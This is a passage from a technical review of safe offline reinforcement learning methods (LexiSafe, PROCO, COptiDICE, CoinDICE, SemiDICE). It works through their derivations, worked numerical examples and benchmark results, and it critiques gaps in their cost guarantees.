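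The second theorem bounds how much less reward the phase 2 policy earns than the optimal one, with $r_{\max}$ in place of $c_{\max}$. Together, the two theorems imply that an error of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $pLC\max(c_{\max}^2, r_{\max}^2)/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ samples.

No theorem bounds the cost of the phase 2 policy, which LexiSafe returns. In the three-action example, phase 1 could return A, with a cost of 0.1, and phase 2 could return B, which has a higher reward than the constrained optimum. Both theorems would hold, but the final cost of 0.5 would exceed the limit of 0.3. In practice, the multiplier has to keep the cost within the limit. Yang and colleagues update it with a cost estimate from random batches of the data. They call this estimate unbiased for the current policy, but such batches reflect the behavior policy's cost, so the multiplier can keep rising even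 after the learned policy has become safe.

The proofs also have gaps. They bound the largest error over all state-action pairs by the average error over the data times $\sqrt C$, but a density ratio only converts one average into another and doesn't bound the maximum. For example, an error of 1 on 0.01% of the data and 0 elsewhere has a root-mean-square size of 0.01, but its maximum is 1. The result also needs a further assumption, such as Bellman completeness, because of the lower bound by Foster and colleagues.

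The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained five seeds on each of 12 tasks and compared the results with earlier methods, including LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains separate models for safety and reward. (The BC-Safe costs below are recomputed from the individual tasks, because the printed averages do not match them.)

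| Method | Reward, 5 speed-limit tasks | Normalized cost | Reward, 7 Bullet tasks | Normalized cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 9 of 12 |
| CPQ | −0.08 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 7 of 12 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 12 of 12 |
| LSPC | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 12 of 12 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 12 of 12 |

LexiSafe uses more of the cost budget than LSPC and gets slightly more reward. The selected tasks leave out the button and navigation tasks, on which LSPC exceeded the tighter limits that Keswani and colleagues set. On one MetaDrive task, a version of LexiSafe for several costs prioritized avoiding crashes, then keeping to the speed limit. It met both cost limits, while IQL with a fixed weighted sum of reward and costs did not, even with crash weights up to 5,000.

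### When the data contain few violations

Every method in this section learns about danger from recorded violations. If the log contains none, the cost is zero everywhere, $h$ is $-1$ everywhere, and the critic labels all states feasible. This can easily happen when a human supervisor stops a robot just before each collision. The last recorded state is safe, but without the supervisor the robot's momentum would carry it into the obstacle. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call such states safe but infeasible.

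The PROCO method makes up for the missing violations with outside knowledge. A large language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cost function, with instructions to be stricter than the description. PROCO then checks that the function flags all of the few unsafe transitions available, at most 100, and an acceptable share of the safe data. If it doesn't, PROCO returns the results to the language model for another attempt.

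PROCO then trains an ensemble of models that predict the next state, and simulates short trajectories starting from recorded states, using the current policy plus random noise. It keeps only the trajectories that contain a violation. The hazard critic learns from both these trajectories and the log. For simulated steps, it uses the worst next state that any model in the ensemble predicts.

Xue and colleagues prove that this identifies every infeasible state when $\gamma$ is large enough, under two assumptions. Any infeasible state must lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps whatever the actions, and the ensemble must always contain the true dynamics. A second theorem allows model errors. If the violation lies $t$ steps ahead, it bounds the hazard value from below by

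$$(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min}+\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[h(s_t)]-\gamma^t\,t\,K\delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures the one-step model error and $K$ how strongly $h$ reacts to a change in the state distribution. (The paper defines $\delta$ as a KL divergence, but a bound linear in $\delta$ needs the total variation distance.) With $h$ equal to $-1$ or 25 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound stays positive for $K\delta$ up to 8.3 when the violation is 3 steps away, but only up to 2.5 when it is 10 steps away. This is the reason for the strict cost function: it marks states near the danger as unsafe too, which shortens the distance that the models have to predict.

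On SafetyGymnasium tasks with only safe or almost only safe data, Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to existing algorithms improved safety by more than 400%. PROCO needs its assumption about the ensemble to hold for dangerous transitions, but the assumption is hardest to justify there because the models were trained on safe ones. A strict cost function compensates for moderate prediction errors, but if all the models wrongly predict that the robot stops in time, the simulations contain no violation to learn from.

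## Optimizing the distribution of visited states and actions: COptiDICE

Methods based on IQL estimate the cost of one policy and then deploy another, because weighted cloning does not reproduce the policy that the critic evaluates. Another family of methods learns the policy's occupancy measure, which is how much time the policy spends on each recorded state-action pair. These methods can compute the reward, the cost and the policy from that measure.

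In practice these methods learn the density ratio $w(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, and their names usually end in DICE, for distribution correction estimation. The idea goes back to *DualDICE* (2019), which estimates the ratio for a fixed policy without knowing the behavior policy. It fits a function to a Bellman equation with zero reward so that the residuals, the amounts by which the equation fails to hold, equal the density ratios. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon et al., 2021) uses the same approach to find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, and *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) adds the cost limit.

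### The penalized linear program

Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure $d$, so a CMDP is a linear program in $d$. COptiDICE subtracts a penalty for moving away from the data:

$$\max_{d\ge0}\ \mathbb E_{d}[r(s,a)]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{D}\Big[f\Big(\frac{d(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\Big)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb E_d[c(s,a)]\le\hat c,\qquad \sum_{a'}d(s',a')=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

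Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $f$ is a strictly convex function with $f(1)=0$. Since the shares in $d$ add up to 1, the discounted cost limit $\tau$ becomes a limit on the average cost per step, $\hat c=(1-\gamma)\tau$. For example, a discounted limit of 30 with $\gamma=0.99$ becomes $\hat c=0.3$. The second constraint, the Bellman flow constraint, requires the share of time spent in a state to equal the share that comes from starting there plus the share that comes from transitions into it. Without it, the program could put all its weight on the best recorded state-action pair, even if no policy can stay there.

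The weight $\alpha$ controls the degree of pessimism. With $f(w)=\frac12(w-1)^2$, the penalty equals $\frac{\alpha}{2}(\mathbb E_D[w^2]-1)$, so it grows with the average squared density ratio, a standard measure of coverage. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the data in a one-state problem, and a policy takes it half of the time. The ratio for that action is then 50 and the penalty is about $12\alpha$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is about 1.2, which is more than the expected reward of any policy.

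COptiDICE puts a soft penalty on divergence from the data and treats the cost limit as a hard constraint, so it avoids the conflict that Xu and colleagues found between a cost limit and a fixed divergence budget. When the limit in the three-action example is 0.15, COptiDICE moves as far from the data as the limit requires and reaches the optimal reward of 0.45.

### From the program to a single minimization

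The program contains unknown transition probabilities and an expectation over a policy that nobody has run. Lagrange multipliers remove both. Attach $\lambda\ge0$ to the cost limit and one multiplier $\nu(s)$ to the flow constraint of each state, then collect everything that multiplies $d(s,a)$. The result is

$$e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)-\nu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu(s').$$

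This is an advantage for the price-adjusted reward $r-\lambda c$, with $\nu$ in the role of the state value. Writing $d=w\,d^D$ turns the expectation over $d$ into one over the data:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\,\nu}\ \max_{w\ge0}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda\hat c+\mathbb E_D\big[w\,e_{\lambda,\nu}-\alpha f(w)\big].$$

The order of minimum and maximum does not matter if Slater's condition holds. The inner maximization now splits into a separate problem for each pair, and setting its derivative $e_{\lambda,\nu}-\alpha f'(w)$ to zero gives

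$$w^*_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\ (f')^{-1}\Big(\frac{e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big\}.$$

For the quadratic $f$, this is $\max\{0,\,1+e_{\lambda,\nu}/\alpha\}$. A pair with zero advantage keeps its share of the data, and a pair whose advantage is below $-\alpha$ drops out. Substituting the solution leaves a loss in $\lambda$ and $\nu$ alone:

$$L(\lambda,\nu)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda\hat c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb E_D\Big[\Big(1+\frac{e_{\lambda,\nu}}{\alpha}\Big)_+^2-1\Big].$$

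The advantage is linear in $\lambda$ and $\nu$, so $L$ is convex. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\hat c-\mathbb E_D[w^*c]$, the unused part of the budget, and its derivative with respect to $\nu(s)$ is the flow mismatch in state $s$. At the minimum, the reweighted data therefore satisfy both the flow constraint and the cost limit. CBPL and actor-critic methods handle the policy, its cost and the multiplier in separate steps, while COptiDICE, at least in its exact form, handles all three in a single convex minimization.

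If no mixture of recorded actions meets the limit, the loss has no minimum and $\lambda$ grows without bound.

### Why unseen actions never enter the loss

Every term in $L$ uses a recorded reward and cost, and the values $\nu$ of a recorded state and the states that followed it. Since $\nu$ takes only a state as input, the algorithm doesn't estimate values for unrecorded actions or take a maximum over actions.

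AlgaeDICE, an earlier method, starts from the same penalized objective but attaches a flow constraint to every state-action pair, so its loss includes the value of the action that the current policy would take next. In the OptiDICE paper, Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on a problem with one state, actions between $-1$ and 1, and data from only part of that range. The value estimates of an ordinary actor-critic diverged and led its policy to choose actions outside the data. AlgaeDICE did no better when $\alpha$ was small, while OptiDICE kept its actions within the recorded range. OptiDICE also beat all eight other algorithms on seven of 15 standard tasks without cost limits, but it did poorly on some of the rest, scoring 22 on one walking task where the best baseline scored 81.

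The derivation assumes that the data contain every state-action pair, which is unrealistic. Lee and colleagues show that without this assumption, the same loss solves a smaller CMDP that contains only the recorded pairs. Action C in the three-action example is not in this smaller CMDP, so its fitted reward of 0.9 cannot affect the learned policy. If the data contain only one action in each state, the algorithm returns the behavior policy.

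Solving the smaller problem exactly can give state-action pairs a ratio of zero only because recordings end right after them. If a state appears in the log only as the last state of an episode, $\nu$ in that state enters the loss only through the pairs that lead there, and the minimization lowers it until those pairs get a ratio of zero. A neural network for $\nu$ weakens this effect because it generalizes from nearby states. OptiDICE also treats true terminal states as leading back to themselves.

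### The three-action example

With one state and one step, the flow constraint only requires the shares of A and B to add up to 1, and $\nu$ is a single number. If B's share is $0.4+\delta$, where 0.4 is its share in the data, the reward is $0.56+0.4\delta$ and the quadratic penalty is about $2.08\,\alpha\delta^2$. Without a cost limit, the best choice is $\delta=0.096/\alpha$. The cost limit of 0.3 allows $\delta$ up to 0.1.

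| $\alpha$ | Share of B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Reward | Cost | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.0% | 0.984 | 1.024 | 0.564 | 0.264 | 0 |
| 2 | 44.8% | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.579 | 0.279 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.833 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.833 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

When $\alpha$ is below 0.96, the cost limit binds and COptiDICE finds the constrained optimum, with ratios of 0.833 and 1.25. With $\alpha=2$, the penalty stops the policy before it reaches the cost limit, at a reward of 0.579 and a cost of 0.279. More data would not help at a fixed $\alpha$, because the estimates in this example are already exact. Instead, $\alpha$ has to shrink as the dataset grows, as it does in the small experiments below.

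The multiplier $\lambda$ also has a different meaning here than in the plain Lagrangian game. At $\alpha=0.5$, the penalty provides about half of the pressure holding the policy back from B, so $\lambda$ is only 0.48 instead of 1.

### An upper bound on the cost

As in CBPL, if the limit binds and the estimated cost is too low, the policy exceeds the limit by the amount of the underestimate. The divergence penalty does not prevent this, because it penalizes distance from the data, not errors in the cost estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the limit with an upper bound on the cost.

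To get the bound, an imaginary adversary changes the weights of the records $x=(s_0,s,a,s')$ to make the policy look as costly as possible. The ratios $w$ stay fixed, and the new weights $\tilde p$ must stay within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the data:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde p}[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\varepsilon$$

and the Bellman flow constraint for the reweighted records. That constraint stops the adversary from, say, inflating the time spent in a dangerous state without also inflating the time spent on the way there. Lagrangian duality turns this problem into a minimization as well:

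$$\min_{\kappa\ge0,\,\chi}\ \kappa\log\mathbb E_D\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac1\kappa\big(w(s,a)\,(c(s,a)+\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s))+(1-\gamma)\chi(s_0)\big)\Big)\Big]+\kappa\varepsilon.$$

The multiplier $\kappa$ belongs to the KL limit and $\chi(s)$ to the flow constraint. The adversary's best weights are proportional to the exponential, so records with a high weighted cost count more. If $w$ satisfies the flow constraint on the data, the terms with $\chi$ cancel on average. They can only reduce the spread of the values inside the exponential, and the minimization chooses $\chi$ to make the bound as tight as possible. For small $\varepsilon$, the bound is roughly

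$$\mathbb E_D[w\,c]+\sqrt{2\varepsilon V},$$

where $V$ is the variance that remains after this reduction.

In the three-action example, suppose each record of A has a 10% chance of a violation with cost 1, and each record of B has a 50% chance. For a policy that takes B 45% of the time, $V$ is about 0.172. With 1,000 records, the standard error of the cost estimate is 0.013, and $\varepsilon\approx0.0012$ raises the estimate by 0.02, about one and a half standard errors. The policy's true cost is 0.28, so the bound is 0.30. If the limit binds, the reward is 0.58 instead of 0.60. With $\alpha=2$, the limit would still not quite bind.

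The adversary can only reweight recorded outcomes. If every record of A had a cost of exactly 0.1 and every record of B exactly 0.5, the adversary could not change the weights in this example, because the two weights must satisfy two equations. This restriction matters more for rare accidents. If an action has a 5% chance of a violation, there is a 36% chance that 20 records of it contain none. Its estimated cost is then zero for any $\varepsilon$. A confidence width based on counts, like those in the earlier bandit example, would still allow for accidents missing from the data.

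Adding the bound turns COptiDICE from a single minimization into three simultaneous updates. It lowers $L$ over $\nu$, minimizes the adversary's loss over $\kappa$ and $\chi$, and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the difference between the limit and the bound.

### What CoinDICE proves

The reweighting comes from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which computes confidence intervals for the value of one fixed policy. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value the policy can have under any reweighting of the records within a small divergence of the data. *CoinDICE* needs only two optimizations to find these endpoints, whereas the bootstrap resamples the data many times and repeats the evaluation each time.

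The main theorem is asymptotic. As the number of records $n$ grows, the interval contains the true value with the intended probability, provided that the records are independent, the optimal solution is unique and the chosen features can represent the policy's value function. For a 95% interval, the KL radius is $1.92/n$, half of the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. (The COptiDICE paper gives the full quantile, $3.84/n$. The difference is on the safe side and makes the margin about 1.4 times as wide.)

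Dai and colleagues also prove a result for finite data, but its radius must grow with the complexity of the function classes. For two classes of VC dimension 10, a standard measure of complexity, and a million records, the value that replaces 3.84 must be over 9,000, which makes the interval about 50 times as wide. They call this bound conservative and use the asymptotic version in their experiments. In 200 repetitions on each of several small problems, the asymptotic intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling and contained the true value about as often as intended. They contained the true value less reliably on a robot arm with a neural network, which Dai and colleagues attribute to optimization difficulties.

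None of this guarantees the safety of a policy chosen using the same data. A 95% upper bound on a fixed policy's cost is occasionally too low, and an optimizer tends to select policies for which it is too low, since they offer high reward at a seemingly acceptable cost. If 50 policies had true costs just above the limit, each with an independent 5% chance that its upper bound fell below the limit, at least one would pass in 92% of data sets. Policies evaluated on the same records have correlated errors, so the actual probability would be lower, but still above 5%. A valid guarantee would have to hold for all candidate policies at once, as in the theory of Jiang and Xie.

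COptiDICE also simplifies the bound by reusing the density ratios from the main optimization for every reweighting. CoinDICE computes new ratios each time, because the same policy would visit different states if the transitions were slightly different. Reusing the ratios removes one level of nested optimization. But the product of new weights and old ratios can describe a slightly different policy, because the adversary may also shift weight between two actions in the same state. The bound therefore covers a neighborhood of policies and environments instead of one policy in all plausible environments. The COptiDICE paper has two propositions, which establish the closed-form ratio and the adversary's loss, but no theorem about the true cost of the returned policy.

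The radius in the experiments does not correspond to a confidence level either. For small problems, Lee and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.1/N$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. The margin is 0.45 standard errors if each trajectory counts as one independent observation. If each transition counts as one instead, the margin can be as large as 3.2 standard errors, since a trajectory has up to 50 transitions. The actual margin is somewhere between these values, so $\varepsilon$ is best understood as a tuning parameter.

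### The experiments with random problems

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs with 50 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.95$. Each action leads to one of four random states. One hard-to-reach state gives a reward of 1, and the first action always has zero cost, so a safe policy always exists. The cost limit was 0.1 per step. The behavior policy's reward was 90% of the way from a random policy's reward to the constrained optimum, and its cost was either 0.09, just within the limit, or 0.11, just above it. The data sets had between 10 and 2,000 trajectories.

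Lee and colleagues compared COptiDICE with three baselines. The first cloned the behavior policy. The second estimated the transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies and solved the resulting CMDP as if the estimates were exact. The third, C-SPIBB, adds a cost multiplier to SPIBB, which follows the behavior policy wherever an action has too few records (fewer than five in these experiments). They also ran COptiDICE without the upper bound.

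With safe data, the second baseline far exceeded the cost limit on small data sets and did not improve on the behavior policy's reward, because it exploited state-action pairs with very few records. C-SPIBB and COptiDICE without the bound consistently improved the reward and came closer to meeting the limit. Full COptiDICE met the limit much more strictly and still had a higher reward than the second baseline and C-SPIBB.

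On the unsafe data, by contrast, cloning, the estimated model, C-SPIBB and COptiDICE without the bound all broke the limit, even though the last two are pessimistic. Staying close to a behavior policy that breaks the limit makes the learned policy break it too. Only COptiDICE with the bound generally met the limit, but it earned a lower reward on the smallest data sets. The same pattern held when Lee and colleagues varied the limit from 0.08 to 0.12, mixed safe and unsafe trajectories, or removed one or two of the four actions from the data.

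These results are averages over 10,000 problems. Someone with a single data set needs to know how often the policy exceeded the limit, which can't be determined from an average cost below 0.1.

### The control tasks

The second set of experiments used four simulated tasks from the Real-World RL suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. A step had a cost of 1 if it broke a constraint on positions, joint angles or joint speeds. The limit on the average cost was 0.1 for the cart and the two-legged walker and 0.3 for the other two. The data came from many intermediate versions of an online agent trained under various cost limits. Lee and colleagues chose what fraction of the trajectories met the constraint.

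When 80% of the trajectories were safe, behavior cloning mostly stayed within the cost limit but earned little reward. Critic regularized regression (CRR), an offline algorithm without constraints, earned much more but did not reliably stay within the limit. CRR with a cost multiplier had a lower cost than cloning on the three walking robots but also a clearly lower reward. COptiDICE without the bound often broke the limit. With the bound, it broke the limit less often and earned significantly more than cloning, and a larger $\varepsilon$ made it more conservative.

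On the two-legged walker, Lee and colleagues also tested data sets in which 50% and 20% of the trajectories were safe. Rewards and costs rose for every method, and COptiDICE without the bound severely violated the constraint when most of the data were unsafe. The full method was more robust across all three data sets.

The comparison with constrained CRR is weaker than it looks. That baseline updates its multiplier with the cost critic's average over recorded state-action pairs, so it does not measure the cost of its learned policy. Lee and colleagues also searched over three values of $\alpha$ for each task, whereas a user with only logged data would have to choose $\alpha$ from off-policy estimates.

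### Approximations in the neural version

For large state spaces, COptiDICE uses neural networks to represent $\nu$, $\chi$ and the policy. The loss is then no longer convex in the network parameters, and the method makes three further approximations.

The first concerns the average over next states inside $e_{\lambda,\nu}$. The data usually contain only one next state per state-action pair, so the neural version uses $\nu(s')$ from that single record. Because the loss is convex in $e$, this gives an upper bound on the true loss, which is exact if transitions are deterministic. In random environments, the algorithm can give high ratios to lucky outcomes rather than good decisions. Let $\alpha=0.1$, and suppose the advantage computed from one record is $0.4$ with probability 10% and $-0.2$ otherwise. The mean is $-0.14$, so the exact ratio is zero. But the lucky records get a ratio of 5 and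 the others 0, for an average of 0.5. In effect, the algorithm solves a problem in which the agent can influence chance, subject to a penalty set by $\alpha$. The cost estimate has the same flaw, because the ratios can give less weight to transitions that led somewhere dangerous by chance. The control tasks have deterministic physics, so they do not expose this problem.

The second approximation affects the adversary's loss, which contains the logarithm of an average over all the data. The neural version averages over batches of 1,024 records instead. Because the logarithm is concave, the batch version is too low on average, which is the unsafe direction. If one record in 10,000 dominates the exponential average, about 90% of batches do not contain it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report that the approximation worked well in practice.

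Third, a density ratio cannot choose actions, so COptiDICE trains a policy by weighted behavior cloning, with $w$ as the weights. This policy can represent several separate actions per state. Lee and colleagues had rejected cloning in the OptiDICE paper because the policy then learns only from the part of the data that the optimal policy would also visit, which can be very small. They instead trained the policy in all recorded states to match the reweighted action probabilities. The cost bound in COptiDICE applies to the ratios, and cloning errors can raise the deployed policy's cost, a problem that later linear-programming methods address. COptiDICE also replaces the quadratic $f$ below $w=1$ with a function that gives ratios of $e^{\,e_{\lambda,\nu}/\alpha}$. These are never exactly zero, but a pair with an advantage of $-1$ at $\alpha=0.1$ gets a weight of only 0.00005.

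### Results on the larger benchmark

Independent tests have been less favorable. Liu and colleagues describe COptiDICE's results on their 38 tasks as mixed, with violations on some, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) concludes that methods of this type have not performed strongly on such benchmarks despite their theory. Kim, Seo and colleagues ran the same tasks with five training seeds in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The table shows their averages for COptiDICE, imitation of all the data, and imitation of only the safe trajectories.

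| Method | SafetyGymnasium reward | Normalized cost | Bullet reward | Normalized cost | MetaDrive reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 0.47 | 2.36 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Cloning, safe data | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| COptiDICE | 0.48 | 1.78 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 1.58 |

COptiDICE's cost was below the limit on only 12 of the 38 tasks.

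On the 16 SafetyGymnasium tasks in which a robot navigates, pushes boxes or presses buttons, COptiDICE performed much like cloning all the data. Its reward was within 0.03 of cloning's on 12 tasks, and on several its cost was almost the same too. This suggests that the ratios stayed close to 1 or that cloning with them lost most of their information, but the averages don't show which. Kim and colleagues propose another reason for this family's weak results in large state spaces: the optimal ratios can be zero for every recorded action in a state, so the policy learns nothing there. Their fix changes how the algorithm trains $\nu$, but a naive version of it ruins the cost estimate.

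## Semi-gradient distribution correction and the loss of the cost estimate

OptiDICE and its constrained version, COptiDICE, lag on large continuous tasks. A small change to the training of $\nu$ raises scores considerably, but it invalidates the cost estimate that made these methods attractive for constrained problems.

### Two gradients that nearly cancel

The OptiDICE loss contains both $\nu(s)$ and $\nu(s')$ for each record, inside the same nonlinear term. The gradient of that term for one record is

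$$w(s,a)\,\big(\gamma\nabla\nu(s')-\nabla\nu(s)\big).$$

*ODICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the part with $\nabla\nu(s)$ the forward gradient and the part with $\nabla\nu(s')$ the backward gradient. Consecutive states of a simulated robot are a fraction of a second apart, so a neural network's gradients at the two states are nearly the same. If they were identical, the two parts would sum to $-(1-\gamma)\nabla\nu(s)$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ is 1% of the forward part. The forward gradient pulls $\nu(s)$ up towards the value of the best recorded action, so this cancellation removes most of the learning signal.

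A semi-gradient update drops the backward part of the gradient and treats $r+\gamma\nu(s')$ as a fixed target, as is standard in online deep reinforcement learning. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this update in a family of offline algorithms called f-DVL. It also shows that XQL, an existing algorithm with a different motivation, is a semi-gradient method of the same type.

Dropping the backward gradient is not enough by itself. The remaining loss pushes $\nu$ down only in starting states, through the term $(1-\gamma)\mathbb E_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]$. In any other state the loss can only fall as $\nu(s)$ rises, so $\nu(s)$ would rise until every weight there was zero. Semi-gradient methods therefore average $\nu$ over all recorded states instead of the starting states. Kim and colleagues justify this with the flow constraint. If the data come from a policy with the same starting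 distribution, then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]=\mathbb E_D\big[\nu(s)-\gamma\nu(s')\big],$$

and ignoring the gradient through $\nu(s')$ here too leaves $\mathbb E_D[\nu(s)]$. The replacement is thus a second use of the semi-gradient step.

They call the resulting algorithm SemiDICE. It has two losses:

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb E_D\Big[\nu(s)+\alpha f_0^*\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big],\qquad \min_Q\ \mathbb E_D\big[(r+\gamma\nu(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

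For the quadratic penalty, $f_0^*(y)=\frac12\big((1+y)_+^2-1\big)$. Both losses use only recorded actions, as in IQL, and the first replaces IQL's expectile loss. The separate $Q$ also fixes OptiDICE's problem with random transitions, because it averages over next states before the nonlinear function is applied, so a lucky outcome no longer gets a high weight.

On nine robot locomotion data sets without cost limits, SemiDICE had an average normalized score of 75 and OptiDICE 49. SemiDICE scored higher on eight of the nine, with the largest gaps on data sets of mixed quality (74 against 20 on one Hopper set). Kim and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ throughout, so tuning might narrow the gap. In small random problems, where a table replaces the network, they found no significant difference between well-tuned methods.

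### A ratio of policies

In the exact version, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\nu(s)$ is the flow mismatch in state $s$. SemiDICE drops the inflow, so the derivative becomes

$$d^D(s)\Big(1-\sum_a\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)\Big),\qquad w(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,(f')^{-1}\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big\}.$$

At the optimum, therefore, $\sum_a\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=1$ in every recorded state (Kim and colleagues, Proposition 4.1). So $w(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is a policy $\pi$, and the learned weight is the policy ratio $w(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) independently derived the same result in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*.

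The density ratio that COptiDICE needs has another factor:

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}=\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^D(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

The first factor, the state ratio, measures how much more often the new policy visits the state than the data do. SemiDICE leaves it out. Averaging cost over the data with the policy ratio gives

$$\mathbb E_D[w(a\mid s)\,c(s,a)]=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^D,\,a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)],$$

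the cost of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. (The proposition says that the weight violates the flow constraint. That is true in general, but with a single state, as in the three-action example, the two ratios coincide.)

A two-state problem is enough to show the loss of the cost estimate. Episodes start in state 1, where the agent can stay or enter state 2. The only action in state 2 leads back to state 1. Each step has a reward and a cost of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. The behavior policy enters state 2 from state 1 with probability 0.25, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the cost limit is 0.3 per step. A policy that enters with probability $p$ spends a share $\gamma p/(1+\gamma p)$ of its time in state 2, which is 0.198 for the behavior policy. The best policy within the limit enters with probability about 0.43.

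With $\alpha=0.1$, the quadratic penalty and a multiplier of zero, SemiDICE's solution is to enter every time.

| | State 1, enter | State 1, stay | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.200 | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy ratio | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Density ratio | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |

The density ratio gives a cost of $0.198\times2.51=0.497$, which is the true cost of always entering. The policy ratio gives 0.198. State 2 has only one action, so its policy ratio is always 1 and the estimate stays at 0.198 for every policy. A naive constrained SemiDICE compares 0.198 with the limit of 0.3, lowers the multiplier to zero and returns a policy whose cost is 66% over the limit. If the limit were 0.15, the estimate would always exceed it. The multiplier would then grow forever, and the policy would never enter state 2, although the limit allows entering about 18% of the time.

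Checking that the weights average to 1 over the data doesn't detect the error, because both rows of ratios pass. More data would not help either, since every number in the table is exact.

Other semi-gradient methods have related problems. The weights of f-DVL sum to $(1-\beta)/\beta$ in each state, where $\beta$ is the weight on its nonlinear term, so at $\beta=0.9$ they are a policy ratio divided by nine. ODICE keeps the part of the backward gradient that is perpendicular to the forward one. Mao and colleagues show that this part keeps the policy near recorded states as well as recorded actions, and ODICE's scores on the nine locomotion data sets average about 84. But Kim and colleagues tested ODICE on 300 random problems with 30 states and found that its weights were generally neither policy ratios nor stationary distribution ratios.

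### Why the reward stays high

SemiDICE has lost the flow constraint, but it still solves a sensible problem. Kim and colleagues show that it approximates

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,D_f\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

known as behavior-regularized reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent pays a fee for the distance between its action probabilities and those of the data. OptiDICE charges for the distance between whole occupancy measures, so it also penalizes visiting the recorded states in different proportions.

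The approximation concerns the value that passes back to earlier states. In the exact solution (their Proposition 4.2), the minimizer $U(s)$ of the first loss is only an intermediate quantity, and the state's value is

$$V(s)=U(s)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\Big[f_0^*\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-U(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big].$$

SemiDICE uses $U$ in place of $V$. For the quadratic penalty, the missing term is $\frac{\alpha}{2}(\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[w^2]-1)$, which equals the penalty for that state. SemiDICE therefore subtracts the penalty twice when it computes the values of earlier states. This makes it more conservative than the stated objective, but the weights are still a valid policy ratio. XQL needs no such approximation because its KL penalty makes the missing term a constant. However, its loss contains an exponential, and Sikchi and colleagues found that training can diverge.

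Kim and colleagues also attribute the higher scores to avoiding a problem already mentioned as a reason for COptiDICE's weak results, that the optimal density ratios can be zero for every recorded action in a state. This matters because a learned policy makes small errors and may lead the robot into such a state. SemiDICE's weights sum to one in each state, so at least one recorded action always has positive weight, and every recorded state contributes to training. Kim and colleagues show a grid map on which OptiDICE left some states without any action, but no experiment separates this effect from that of the gradients.

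Xu, Li and colleagues consider the same property a weakness. Weighting actions in every state makes the network imitate behavior in states that a good policy would avoid, which can worsen its choices in similar states. Their method, IDRL, recovers the density ratio, deletes the records with zero weight and repeats the process on the rest. IDRL averaged 90.8 on the locomotion tasks, compared with 56.8 when it filtered with the policy ratio.

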